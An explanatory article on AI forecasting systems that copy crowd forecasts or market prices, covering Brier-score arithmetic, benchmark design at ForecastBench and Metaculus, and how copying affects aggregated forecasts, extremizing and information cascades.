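# Automated forecasters that echo the crowd or the market price

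## What it means for a forecaster to echo the crowd

An automated forecaster is a computer program that assigns probabilities to future events. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can read a question, look up news about it and write an answer. People forecast many of the same events on betting markets and on websites that collect predictions. These sites publish a running probability for each question, and a program can look it up. An automated forecaster echoes the crowd when the probability it reports is equal, or very close, to the published one.

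In an invented example, a prediction market gives a 36% chance that a country's parliament will pass its budget by 31 December, and three automated systems forecast the same question. The copying system reads the price and reports 36%. The researching system has no access to the price, but it also arrives at 36% after working through the news, the seat counts and the history of earlier budgets. The dissenting system reports 45% because it has found a relevant rule in the parliament's standing orders. If the budget fails at the first vote, a second vote follows within ten days, and abstentions no longer count against it. Few traders know the rule, so the price doesn't reflect it.

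The copying and researching systems will get the same accuracy score whatever the parliament does. But someone who can already see the market price learns nothing from the copying system, and might learn a good deal from the dissenting one.

### Accuracy and contribution

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage) for an event that will either happen or not. A crowd's forecast can be an aggregate or a market price. A crowd aggregate is one probability computed from many people's forecasts, usually a median or a weighted average. For example, the community prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus is, for yes/no questions, the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A market price is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the budget contract trades at 36 cents, people read that as a 36% chance.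 This makes sense because a trader who believed the chance was 45% would expect to make nine cents on every contract bought at 36, and such buying pushes the price up. Fees, and the money traders tie up until the question has its official answer, make this reading somewhat less exact. Aggregates and market prices both change from day to day, so any comparison needs a reference price, meaning the particular price or aggregate at a stated time.

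The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the budget question the arithmetic gives:

| Forecast | Score if the budget passes | Score if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36% (copying and researching systems) | 0.4096 | 0.1296 |
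| 45% (dissenting system) | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, even when the crowd disagrees. A forecaster that believes an event has a 45% chance expects a score of 0.45 × 0.3025 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.2475 if it reports 45%. Reporting 36% to stay near the market would raise its expected score to 0.2556, which is worse.

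The score also gives no credit for independence, because it is calculated only from the forecast and the outcome. Someone who can already see the market price cares about a forecast's marginal contribution, which is how much it improves a prediction that already uses that price or the other available forecasts. A system that copies the price has a marginal contribution of zero on every question it answers that way, and anyone who averages its forecast with the price counts the market twice.

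The researching system's 36% doesn't obviously move the user's estimate either, but it gives the market price some support because the system reached it separately. How much support depends on how far the system's evidence overlaps with what the traders had read. A user who sees "36%" twice, without being told where either number came from, can't tell that one supports the other.

The dissenting system has private information, meaning evidence or reasoning that the price does not already reflect. This information needn't be secret. The standing orders may well be on the parliament's website, but the traders haven't used them. Differing from the price is not useful by itself, and a system that said 45% because of a bug would look the same on the day. The outcome can't settle much either. Suppose 45% is the right probability. The budget then fails 55% of the time, and whenever it fails, the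 dissenting system scores worse than the copying one. The better-informed forecast is therefore more likely to lose than win on this single question, and only a long run of questions can show that it was contributing anything.

### Why the published number is hard to beat

Copying the crowd is a reasonable strategy because crowds usually forecast well. Different people know different things, and their individual errors partly cancel when their forecasts are pooled. In a market, people who spot a mistake in the price can also profit by trading on it, and their trades correct the price. In The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes*, Konstantinos Tsetsos, who studies decision-making at Trinity College Dublin and ran a forecasting project on the 2026 football World Cup, said that betting odds reflect statistical models, team news, injuries, lineups, professional analysis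 and betting patterns. He called consistently beating the odds "difficult, if not impossible".

Restricting the crowd to its best forecasters doesn't obviously help. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, cite a Metaculus analysis in which pooling everyone's forecasts consistently beat pooling only those of the best 5, 10 or up to 30 forecasters by past score. They also point out that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as a question nears resolution, so the age of a price matters. If the parliamentary whips announce a deal on 20 December, the price will jump that afternoon, and a program that copies it that evening will probably beat a careful analyst who answered on the 10th.

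Not every market price is a good forecast. When only a few people have traded a contract, its price is closer to a few individual opinions than to the judgment of a crowd. Karger and colleagues select market questions with a lot of active trading, partly because those questions tend to be of higher quality.

### Two public tests of automated forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of automated forecasters with a new round every two weeks. Each round has 500 questions, in the format described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over a given 30 days than the recent average. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set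 foot on Mars by 2030, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The label "market" also covers sites that aggregate forecasts without any trading. The organisers draw the questions ten days before forecasts are due and record the crowd's forecast for each market question that day, which they call the freeze value. The benchmark judges how hard a market question was by its price on the due date, which can differ from the freeze value. There are two main leaderboards, and the tournament leaderboard accepts any method. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) invites outside teams to give their models whatever information they choose, and the Institute includes the freeze value in the prompt for its own tournament runs. The baseline leaderboard is for models without outside tools, which get no market forecast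 on market questions. The Institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's scores.

Metaculus has held tournaments for forecasting bots since July 2024. It now runs three seasons a year, each with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, counts 274 bots in the summer season. No one may manually adjust a bot's forecasts, and Metaculus compares the bots with its community prediction and with a team of ten professional forecasters.

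### How the crowd's number reaches a model

A crowd forecast or market price can reach a model most directly through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Karger and colleagues ran language models on the same questions with and without the freeze value, and when they included it, they also explained what the number was. The models in those runs certainly had the price, though that alone doesn't show how they used it. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, returned many of the supplied numbers almost unchanged.

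A model with a search tool can also find the market's odds on its own, either on the market's page or in a news story that quotes them. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could do this without being told to, which would blur the line between their two leaderboards. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that entrants on the tournament leaderboard already pull live prices when they submit. It offered no direct evidence of this, though the tournament rules would allow it. Good Judgment also has a stake in how machines compare with superforecasters (people selected for consistently high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), because it sells their forecasts.

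Metaculus designed its tournaments to close this route. A bot that copied the community prediction would do extremely well without being able to reason, as Metaculus put it when describing the first tournament, and reasoning was what the organisers wanted to measure. They therefore

- hid the forecasts of bots and humans while forecasting was active, and kept each bot question open for only 24 hours;
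- took questions from their human competition before the community prediction on them became visible;
- favoured questions whose probability a bot could not easily look up on another site;
- gave a repeated question less weight, because forecasts from its earlier run might be available to copy.

This probably prevents direct copying, but a bot can still find a closely related question. For example, if it has no price for a budget vote by 31 December, it may find one for a vote by 31 March and lower it slightly for the earlier deadline.

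Training is the least visible way for a forecaster to come to echo the crowd. A developer who wants a model to forecast well needs to score its answers to many past questions. The natural method is to compare them with outcomes, but outcomes can take months to arrive, and each is only a yes or no. A market price is available at once and is more finely graded, so the developer may be tempted to use it as the target instead. The original ForecastBench design includes a scoring rule that illustrates the effect. Until a market question is officially resolved, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast on the budget is still 36%, a forecast of 36% scores a perfect 0 and the dissenting system's 45% scores 0.0081, whether or not that system is right about the voting rule. This is defensible as a stopgap for a leaderboard,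 because a score based on the real outcome later replaces it. But a model trained on the same score would learn to predict the crowd. It could then produce crowd-like numbers with no price in its prompt and no market page in its search history, even for questions that no market has listed.

### Copying and updating

A forecast near the market price can come from sensible updating on a good public estimate. Suppose a system researches the budget and estimates a 50% chance that it passes on time, based only on two newspaper articles and the fact that about half of such budgets do. It then sees that the market price is 36%. The traders have very likely read those two articles and much more, so the system gives the price 90% of the weight and its own estimate 10%, which produces a forecast of 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 50 = 37.4%. A user who wants the single most accurate number should want the system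 to do this. But someone who sees only the forecast can't distinguish it from a copied price with some noise added.

Human forecasters also echo the crowd. The superforecasters who took part in ForecastBench had the freeze value too, and Dominus quotes one of them explaining a forecast: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving toward a crowd that was more confident than they had been. The first forecaster may have spent an hour looking for a reason to disagree with the market, or ten seconds, and could have submitted 36% in either case.

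Dominus cautiously concludes that a forecast's closeness to a price is evidence that the two are alike, but doesn't show how the system produced the forecast. With ForecastBench, it can be unclear which price a forecast resembles. A forecast near the due-date price might come from a system that looked up the market that morning, or from one that relied on the freeze value when the market had barely moved in the ten days since the freeze. Outside teams mostly don't publish what they put in their prompts.

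An outsider usually sees only the probability a forecaster reports, so it makes sense to define echoing by that number alone. A forecaster echoes the crowd or the market when its probability is equal or very close to the published one, whatever process produced it. This definition is a bit unfair to a system that reaches the market price through its own research, because it counts as echoing even though it never saw the price.

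Telling the processes apart takes other evidence. A written rationale helps a little, though the reasons a language model gives may not match how it arrived at its answer. A log of the pages it opened is more useful. Stronger evidence comes from running the same system twice, once with the price and once without it or with a false price. If the market stands at 36%, the prompt claims 60%, and the system's answer moves to 59%, the answer depends heavily on the number in the prompt. This doesn't show that the dependence was unreasonable, because a sensible forecaster with little other evidence would also follow a price it had reason to trust. Judging that requires knowing what other information the system had. A system that has read the standing orders, understood how the second vote changes the odds, and still reports 36% is relying too much on the market.

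## Theory: why accuracy scores reward an echo

A forecaster that has information the market price doesn't reflect will, on average, get a better Brier score than one that copies the price. But the improvement is usually tiny, and distinguishing it from luck takes a great many questions. Copying the price gets a good score right away and requires no knowledge of the subject.

### What private information is worth

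Call the market price m, and call p the best forecast that someone could make from the price and the private information together. In the budget example m is 36% and, if the dissenting system is right about the voting rule, p is 45%. Assume that the price is calibrated, which means that events priced at 36% happen about 36% of the time, and likewise at every other price. A forecaster with no private information then can't improve on the price, so for that forecaster p equals m. (If events priced at 36% happened only 30% of the time, anyone who had noticed could beat the market without knowing anything about budgets.)

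Suppose a forecaster reports some number r. The event happens with probability p, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even for the best-informed forecaster, and no choice of r changes it. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for missing p. An echo reports m, so its penalty is (m − p)², while a forecaster that reports p has a penalty of zero. The expected gain from private information is therefore (p − m)² on one question, and the average of (p − m)² over many. In the budget example, the gain is 0.09² = 0.0081, which equals the difference between 0.2556 and 0.2475 calculated earlier.

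Because the disagreement is squared, halving it cuts the gain to a quarter. A forecaster also has little room to disagree near 0% or 100%, even if it knows a lot. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. A more discerning one gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. If the second forecaster's numbers are right, its expected gain over the first is only about 0.0004 per question, a sixth of the gain from correctly moving a 50% price to 55%.

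The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would make the conclave forecast worth more than the move from 50% to 55%. But under any proper score, a forecaster with no private information can't expect to do better than a calibrated price.

### Why the best report leans toward the price

Real forecasters don't know p. They have their own estimate, q, which contains some private information and some error. Provided the errors have nothing to do with how the remaining uncertainty turns out, the expected gain from reporting q instead of echoing is

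average of (m − p)² − average of (q − p)².

So the forecaster beats the echo only if q is closer to p, in mean square, than the price is. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the price typically misses p by 5 percentage points and the forecaster's own estimate typically misses it by 10. The forecaster has private information, but if it reports q, it will score 0.0025 − 0.0100 = −0.0075 per question relative to a copier. It would have to halve its typical error to match the copier's score.

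It can do better by moving only part of the way from the price to its own estimate. Let it report m + w(q − m), where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the errors in q are also unrelated to the gap between p and m, the average squared miss is

(1 − w)² × (typical gap between p and m)² + w² × (typical error in q)².

The best weight to put on the system's own estimate is the squared gap divided by the sum of the squared gap and the squared error, which here is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0100) = 0.2. A system whose research points to 60% when the price is 50% should therefore report 52%. On average, this approach beats the copier by 0.0005 per question, while reporting the research estimate unadjusted loses to it by 0.0075.

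If the forecaster has no information that isn't already in the price, the gap between p and m is zero, the best weight is zero, and copying the price maximises the score. Copying is also honest, because a sensible forecaster in that position believes the price.

### Why the gain takes so long to show

If the price is 50% and the best forecast is 55%, the informed forecaster beats the echo by 0.0475 when the event happens and loses by 0.0525 when it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.55 × 0.0475 − 0.45 × 0.0525 = 0.0025. The score difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.05, twenty times the expected gain.

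Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the noise to 0.05/√n, the standard error. A common rough test asks for a gain of at least twice its standard error. Setting 0.0025 equal to 2 × 0.05/√n gives √n = 40, so n is about 1,600 resolved questions. In general the number is 16p(1 − p)/(p − m)², which gives:

| Market price | Best forecast | Expected gain per question | Resolved questions needed |
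| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 52% | 0.0004 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |
| 36% | 45% | 0.0081 | about 490 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | about 380 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.0400 | about 80 |

Even with 1,600 questions, the informed forecaster has only about an even chance of passing the test, because its measured gain will fall below the expected gain about half the time. With 100 questions, it will score worse than the copier about 31% of the time.

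The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and many aren't. Paleka and colleagues point out that a large share of questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. We learn much less from twenty questions that all depend on one election than from twenty unrelated ones. Questions that the market has nearly settled don't help much either. By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster that can't improve on those prices would need twice as many questions in total.

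Collecting that many resolved questions takes a long time. ForecastBench asks 250 market questions a round, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that only about 100 had resolved in each of two autumn 2025 rounds by 10 April 2026, about five months later. At that rate, it would take about a year to get 1,600 resolved market questions, including sixteen fortnightly rounds and the wait for the last questions to resolve. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 season for bots, so it would need more than five such seasons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a live test that drops events whose probabilities have already converged by the submission deadline. This removes questions on which a copier is nearly unbeatable, but it can leave fewer than 30 questions in a round.

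Testing on past events is faster. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the agent receives a question as of an earlier date, may search only an archive of material published before then, and is scored immediately against the known outcome. This method could supply thousands of questions, though an archive of old web pages may contain old market prices. Paleka and colleagues note that date limits on ordinary search engines are unreliable, so later information can also reach the agent.

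### Leaderboards and training

A leaderboard with a few hundred questions can rank a lucky system above a better-informed one. Suppose 100 systems have no information beyond the price, and each moves every price five points up or down at random so that its forecasts look independent. On 300 questions priced near 50%, each system will on average score 0.0025 per question worse than one that simply copies the price. But the standard error is about 0.003, so the luckiest of the hundred will probably beat the copier by about 0.005. That is twice the expected gain of a system with real information about which way to move the price. To avoid this kind of problem, *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (Metaculus, 2024) proposed selecting one top team of bots to compare with Metaculus's professionals, so that the best result among many comparisons wouldn't mislead anyone.

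A prize for first place can weaken the incentive to echo, because an echo should finish respectably but ties with every other echo and is unlikely to win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who arranged his answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. A bot developer who cares only about first place might do the same, for example by treating the outcome of a close election as certain and answering every related question accordingly. This would make the forecasts less like the crowd's without adding any private information.

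Training on outcomes has the same problem as the leaderboards. Suppose a model starts by answering 50% to every question and can see a calibrated market price of 10%. Learning to report the price improves its expected score by 0.4² = 0.16, 64 times the reward for correctly moving a 50% price to 55%. The smaller reward is also unreliable. On 45% of such questions the event doesn't happen, and training then pushes the model back toward the price even though its reasoning was sound. Sampling a hundred answers to the same question doesn't average out this noise, because one outcome scores all of them.

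Reporting the market price works on every market question, whereas knowing a parliament's standing orders helps on very few. A model that can see prices will therefore probably learn to use them long before it learns much else. The same incentive applies to a program that searches for better prompts by comparing their scores.

### When the crowd is the answer key

An echo is hard to beat when forecasts are scored against actual outcomes. It does much better under the temporary rule that Karger and colleagues used for unresolved market questions, which scores forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast instead. Under that rule, a copy of the crowd's forecast scores perfectly until the crowd's forecast changes.

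A forecaster with private information beats the echo under this rule only if the crowd has moved more than halfway from m to p by scoring day, because until then the old price is closer to the crowd's new price than p is. In the budget example the halfway point is 40.5%. If traders have moved to 40% after hearing rumours of the second vote, the copying system scores 0.0016 and the dissenting system 0.0025. At 42% the dissenting system does better, with 0.0009 against 0.0036.

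Luck affects this score very little, unlike a score based on outcomes. On a question where the crowd stays at 50%, a forecaster that says 55% always scores 0.0025 worse than the echo. A developer who tunes a system on such questions would see the penalty for disagreeing with the crowd within a handful of them, but would need about 1,600 resolved questions to see the reward.

Karger and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to improve as resolution approaches. That defence is fair for a question that closes next week but weak for one that closes in several decades. The 76 market questions in ForecastBench's original comparison between humans and models include some with resolution dates as late as 31 December 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system.

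Under the original rules, even a model that skipped a market question was scored as an echo of the crowd, because the organisers filled in the crowd forecast from the due date. They knew that some would find this too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by scraping the market websites. Dominus reports that the benchmark now fills in 50% for skipped questions.

ForecastBench also appears to have stopped scoring forecasts against the crowd. In Karger and colleagues' April 2025 presentation, the superforecasters' market score still covered all 76 questions, with the unresolved ones compared to the crowd. In August 2026, Dominus recalculated the superforecasters' score from only the 57 market questions that had resolved and got 75.58 on the benchmark's 100-point index, compared with the published 75.6. This is an outsider's reconstruction from public code and data, but such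 a close match would be surprising if unresolved questions still counted.

### The piggybacking argument

Paleka and colleagues use "piggybacking" to describe a broader problem with comparing models to people. Many benchmarks take their questions from forecasting sites, so the human forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results. A developer might then announce that the model matches human performance when it has only copied the humans. For example, a Manifold question asked whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting and explaining their reasoning there since May 2023, so a later model could have picked up both the odds and the arguments. Comparisons between two models can also mislead, because one may have had more access to human forecasts than the other.

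They also applied this argument to ForecastBench's unresolved questions. Those questions are scored against the market's own forecast, so a system that finds the relevant market and copies its recent forecast can, in their words, "trivially achieve gold standard performance".

The argument is weaker when forecasts are scored against real outcomes. A copier can match the price it copies but can't beat it, so a system that clearly beat the market over thousands of questions would have shown that it had private information. But the comparison has to use a price from the same day. Over 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the due-date price about ten days later. That 0.0076 difference is three times the expected gain from correctly moving a 50% price to 55%. A program could beat the freeze value by that much just by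 looking up the later price.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing such flaws would weaken the published claims about model forecasters, but they argue that the tests can't rule out copying. They also note that human forecasters can usually see the crowd's forecast too, but have an incentive to beat it. They therefore propose measuring a system's edge, which is the reference price's score minus the forecaster's score on the same questions. A copier's edge is zero, so there would be no need to hide past prices from the model. Measuring edge exposes copying but doesn't change who ranks first among forecasters answering the same questions, because the price's score is the same for all of them, as *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) points out.

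### When an echo is the right answer

When someone wants only the best available number, a forecasting system should lean on the market price. For example, a town treasurer must decide whether to borrow money in case the national budget is late. The market price is 50%, and the system's own research points to 60%. Given the typical errors assumed above, the treasurer should want the system to report 52%. Reporting 60% to show independence would give the treasurer a less accurate forecast, on average, than copying the market.

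On its own site, Metaculus has made a similar defence of copying. A user commenting on *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* raised the problem of people copying the community prediction (CP). Metaculus agreed that someone who always did so would get a high accuracy score, and added, "The CP is generally a great forecast!" It limits copying by hiding the community prediction on new questions for a while, and said it would do more if copying became a problem.

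A trader who already has the market page open would get more from the 60% and the reasons for it than from the 52%. If the system published both numbers, the trader could check those reasons and decide how much weight to give them, and the treasurer could still use the 52%.

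## Theory: what echoes do to a combined forecast

Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when the errors differ, and copies of one number all have the same error. When forecasters can see a crowd's earlier forecasts, each can become more accurate by moving toward them while the average of their own forecasts becomes less accurate.

### Better forecasters, worse average

Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the share of the vote that a party will win. Research gives each one an unbiased estimate (the forecaster's signal) with an error variance (average squared error) of 1, so the typical miss is about one percentage point. The 100 errors are independent. Every forecaster can also see an earlier crowd estimate with an error variance of 0.1, a typical miss of about 0.3 points. Averaging the estimates of ten earlier forecasters of the same quality would produce such an estimate.

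A forecaster who puts weight w on the crowd estimate and 1 − w on the signal has an error variance of

0.1w² + (1 − w)².

This is smallest when 0.1w = 1 − w, so the best weight on the crowd is w = 1/1.1 = 10/11. Using the crowd estimate therefore cuts each forecaster's error variance from 1 to 0.1 × (10/11)² + (1/11)² = 11/121, or about 0.091.

Now average the 100 reports. The errors in the signals mostly cancel, and their average has a variance of 1/100. But the error in the crowd estimate is the same in every report, so it doesn't cancel at all. The average report has an error variance of

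0.1 × (10/11)² + 0.01 × (1/11)² = 0.0826 + 0.0001, or about 0.083.

If all 100 forecasters had ignored the crowd and reported their own signals, the average would have had an error variance of 0.010. The reports that are best individually give the average an error variance about eight times as large.

| Weight on the crowd estimate | Error variance of one report | Error variance of the average of 100 |
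| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (own signal only) | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1/11 | 0.83 | 0.009 |
| 10/11 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 1 (pure copy) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best weight on the crowd estimate is 1/11 for the group's average, compared with 10/11 for each member's own forecast. The crowd estimate contains as much information as ten forecasters, and the group contains 100, so the crowd should get about a tenth of the weight of the group's own research. But no member improves its own accuracy by lowering its weight on the crowd alone. If one forecaster reports only its signal and the other 99 change nothing, the average's error variance falls from 0.0827 to 0.0812, while that forecaster's own rises from 0.091 to 1. A proper scoring rule therefore pushes all of them toward 10/11.

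Recruiting more forecasters barely helps, because they would all repeat the same crowd error. Even a million of them would leave the error variance at 0.0826. Rilling (2024) likewise notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that the bias caused by shared information in general does not shrink as the crowd grows. A simple average is the optimal combination when forecasters draw on independent and identical sources (Palley, 2016, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*), but their sources are no longer independent when they can all see the same crowd estimate.

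### What a copy does to the average

Adding forecasts equal to the current mean does not change the mean or its accuracy. If ten forecasts average 40% and ninety bots each submit 40%, the average of all hundred is still 40%.

The harm from copying depends on what the copiers would otherwise have submitted. In the vote-share example, the average of ten independent signals has an error variance of 0.1. Adding ninety copies of that average leaves the variance at 0.1, whereas adding ninety more independent signals would reduce it to 0.01. A bot whose developer would never have paid for research therefore does the average no immediate harm by copying it, but a person who has a useful view and submits the crowd's number to protect a score leaves the average less accurate than it could have been.

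Echoes affect a median a little differently, because copies of the mean can move it. The forecasts 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100% have a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. Adding ten copies of the mean would move the median to 40%. Adding copies of the median would leave it unchanged, but other forecasters would then find it much harder to move.

Copying can slow or stop a crowd forecast's response to news. Suppose the crowd forecast on the budget is 36%, from ten forecasters who do research and ninety who copy. The parliament's clerk then confirms the rule about the second vote, and the ten researchers all move to 60%. If the copiers don't update, the mean rises only to 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 36 = 38.4%. If they copy the latest mean every day, the gap to 60% shrinks by a tenth each day, so the mean takes about a week to cover half the distance. The median never moves, because ninety of the hundred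 forecasts are at 36% and the copiers copy 36% again the next day.

Giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does, reduces the influence of forecasts that people have abandoned. It doesn't help with a bot that resubmits the crowd's number every morning, because each resubmission counts as a new forecast.

Copies of a number from outside the group move the group's average and can hide what it contains. Suppose ten people on a forecasting site average 45% on a budget question, and thirty bots on the same site copy a market price of 36%. The site's mean is 38.25%. A user who wants to weight the people and the market equally averages 38.25% with 36% and gets about 37%, but the average of the people's 45% and the market's 36% is 40.5%. The user has counted the market twice and has no way to see this.

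### Ten reports from one coin

How much confidence matching forecasts deserve depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does half the time, so the chance that the drawn coin is the two-headed one is 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. If two forecasters both report 2/3 after watching the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, two heads have come up, and the right combined forecast is 1/(1 + ¼) = 4/5.

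The two reports are identical in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the reports alone which answer is right. The mistake grows quickly with more reports. Each flip that comes up heads doubles the odds, so ten forecasters who each saw a different flip come up heads would justify odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten saw the same flip, or one saw it and the other nine copied, their reports would justify only 67%.

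A statistician can express the same problem as an effective number of forecasters. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts of the same quality. In the vote-share example, the crowd's error accounts for 10/11 of each report's error variance, so ρ is about 0.91 and the effective number is 100/91, or 1.1. Averaging all 100 reports is hardly better than picking one at random, and the two error variances, 0.083 and 0.091, agree with that. Language models can have correlated errors even when none of them sees a price, for example because they learned from much the same text, and the formula applies to them too.

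The reports also look more certain than they are. Their estimates of the vote share differ by only about 0.09 points, since each contains just 1/11 of a separate signal. An analyst who assumed they were independent would divide that spread by √100 and report a standard error of 0.009 points. The average's true typical error is 0.29 points, about thirty times larger. Analysts usually take a narrow spread as a good sign, but forecasters also produce one when they all read the same number.

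### When extremizing goes too far

Echoes can also mislead an aggregator that adjusts the average. Researchers have often found that averages of people's probabilities are too timid, and that pushing them away from 50% improves their Brier scores. They call this extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, replace an average p with

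pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where an exponent a above 1 pushes the probability toward 0% or 100%, and a = 1 leaves it alone. With a = 2.5, the value they use to illustrate the formula, 60% becomes 73%.

The average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, for two reasons. First, a forecaster who should say 90% can err upward by at most ten points but downward by up to ninety, so random errors pull the mean toward the middle. Second, a sensible forecaster who has only part of the evidence holds back, and reports 60% where that evidence would justify a higher number if it were complete. If many forecasters say 60% based on different evidence, their average is also 60%, but someone who knew everything they knew could be much more confident.

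This second reason disappears when the forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose ten systems report 36% for the budget because they all copied a calibrated market price. With an exponent of 2.5, the aggregator turns 36% into 19%. Compared with publishing the price, this worsens the expected Brier score by (0.36 − 0.19)², or about 0.028, which is eleven times the expected gain from correctly moving a 50% price to 55%.

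The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In Satopää and colleagues' symmetric model, N forecasters use equal amounts of information and each pair shares a fraction λ of it. The adjustment depends on N / ((N − 1)λ + 1), which is the expression for the effective number above with overlap in place of correlation. For 100 forecasters, this is 100 when they share nothing, about 2 when each pair shares half, and 1 when they share everything, in which case the average needs no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues expect the adjustment to rise with the number and diversity of forecasters and to fall when forecasters collaborate or share resources. A market price that everyone can look up is one such shared resource.

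Overlap between forecasts can call for the opposite of extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains extremizing as a way to remove the starting probability that every expert's forecast repeats. But when the experts also share later evidence, the group knows less in total than its size suggests, and the aggregator may want to move the average back toward that starting probability. The paper also cites a finding that extremizing does little for teams that share information well, such as teams of superforecasters.

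An organisation can fit the exponent to past questions instead of choosing it by theory. This works as long as the group stays the same. An exponent fitted to several years of forecasts by people who worked separately will be too large once bots that copy the market join the group. The combined forecasts could then become overconfident within a season, even if no individual forecaster gets worse.

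### Cascades

In the vote-share example, everyone sees one old estimate and nobody sees anyone else's report. When forecasters instead report one after another and see the earlier reports, copying can begin after only two or three people and continue indefinitely.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal about which is better, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person can infer that signal. It cancels her own, which leaves the 51% prior, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision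 she did. All 100 people therefore eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and followed her own signal to B, as would everyone after her. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person does to the others a herd externality. The forecaster who relies on the crowd in the vote-share example does similar harm.

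Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, study the same process and call it an informational cascade. It begins when someone's best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on that person's own information. Their basic model can be applied to newspaper editors who predict, one after another, whether the budget will pass. Both outcomes are equally likely at the start, and each editor has a separate source who is right 70% of the time.

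1. The first editor's source expects the budget to pass, so she predicts that it will.
2. The second editor's source agrees, and he predicts the same. (Had his source disagreed, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have tossed a coin.)
3. The third editor's source expects the budget to fail. She has seen two predictions that it will pass. Allowing for the possible coin toss, she puts the chance of passage at 57%, so she ignores her source and predicts that it will pass.
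4. The fourth editor realises that the third would have predicted passage in any case. He has the same evidence from earlier editors as she had, and he ignores his source too.

If the budget is going to pass, the chance that two sources predict passage and the next predicts failure is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785. If it is going to fail, the chance of the same predictions is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The third editor's 57% is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

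A long row of such editors settles on the right prediction about 75% of the time, according to the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues' paper. One editor who trusted her source would be right 70% of the time, so the other editors add only about five percentage points. The majority of 100 separate sources would almost never be wrong.

Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in them relies on the evidence of a few early people. A small piece of public news can make the next person use their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much public news helps when private signals are right 75% of the time. After 1,000 people, the group is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there is no public news, 0.86 if there is one item on average, and 0.98 if there are ten.

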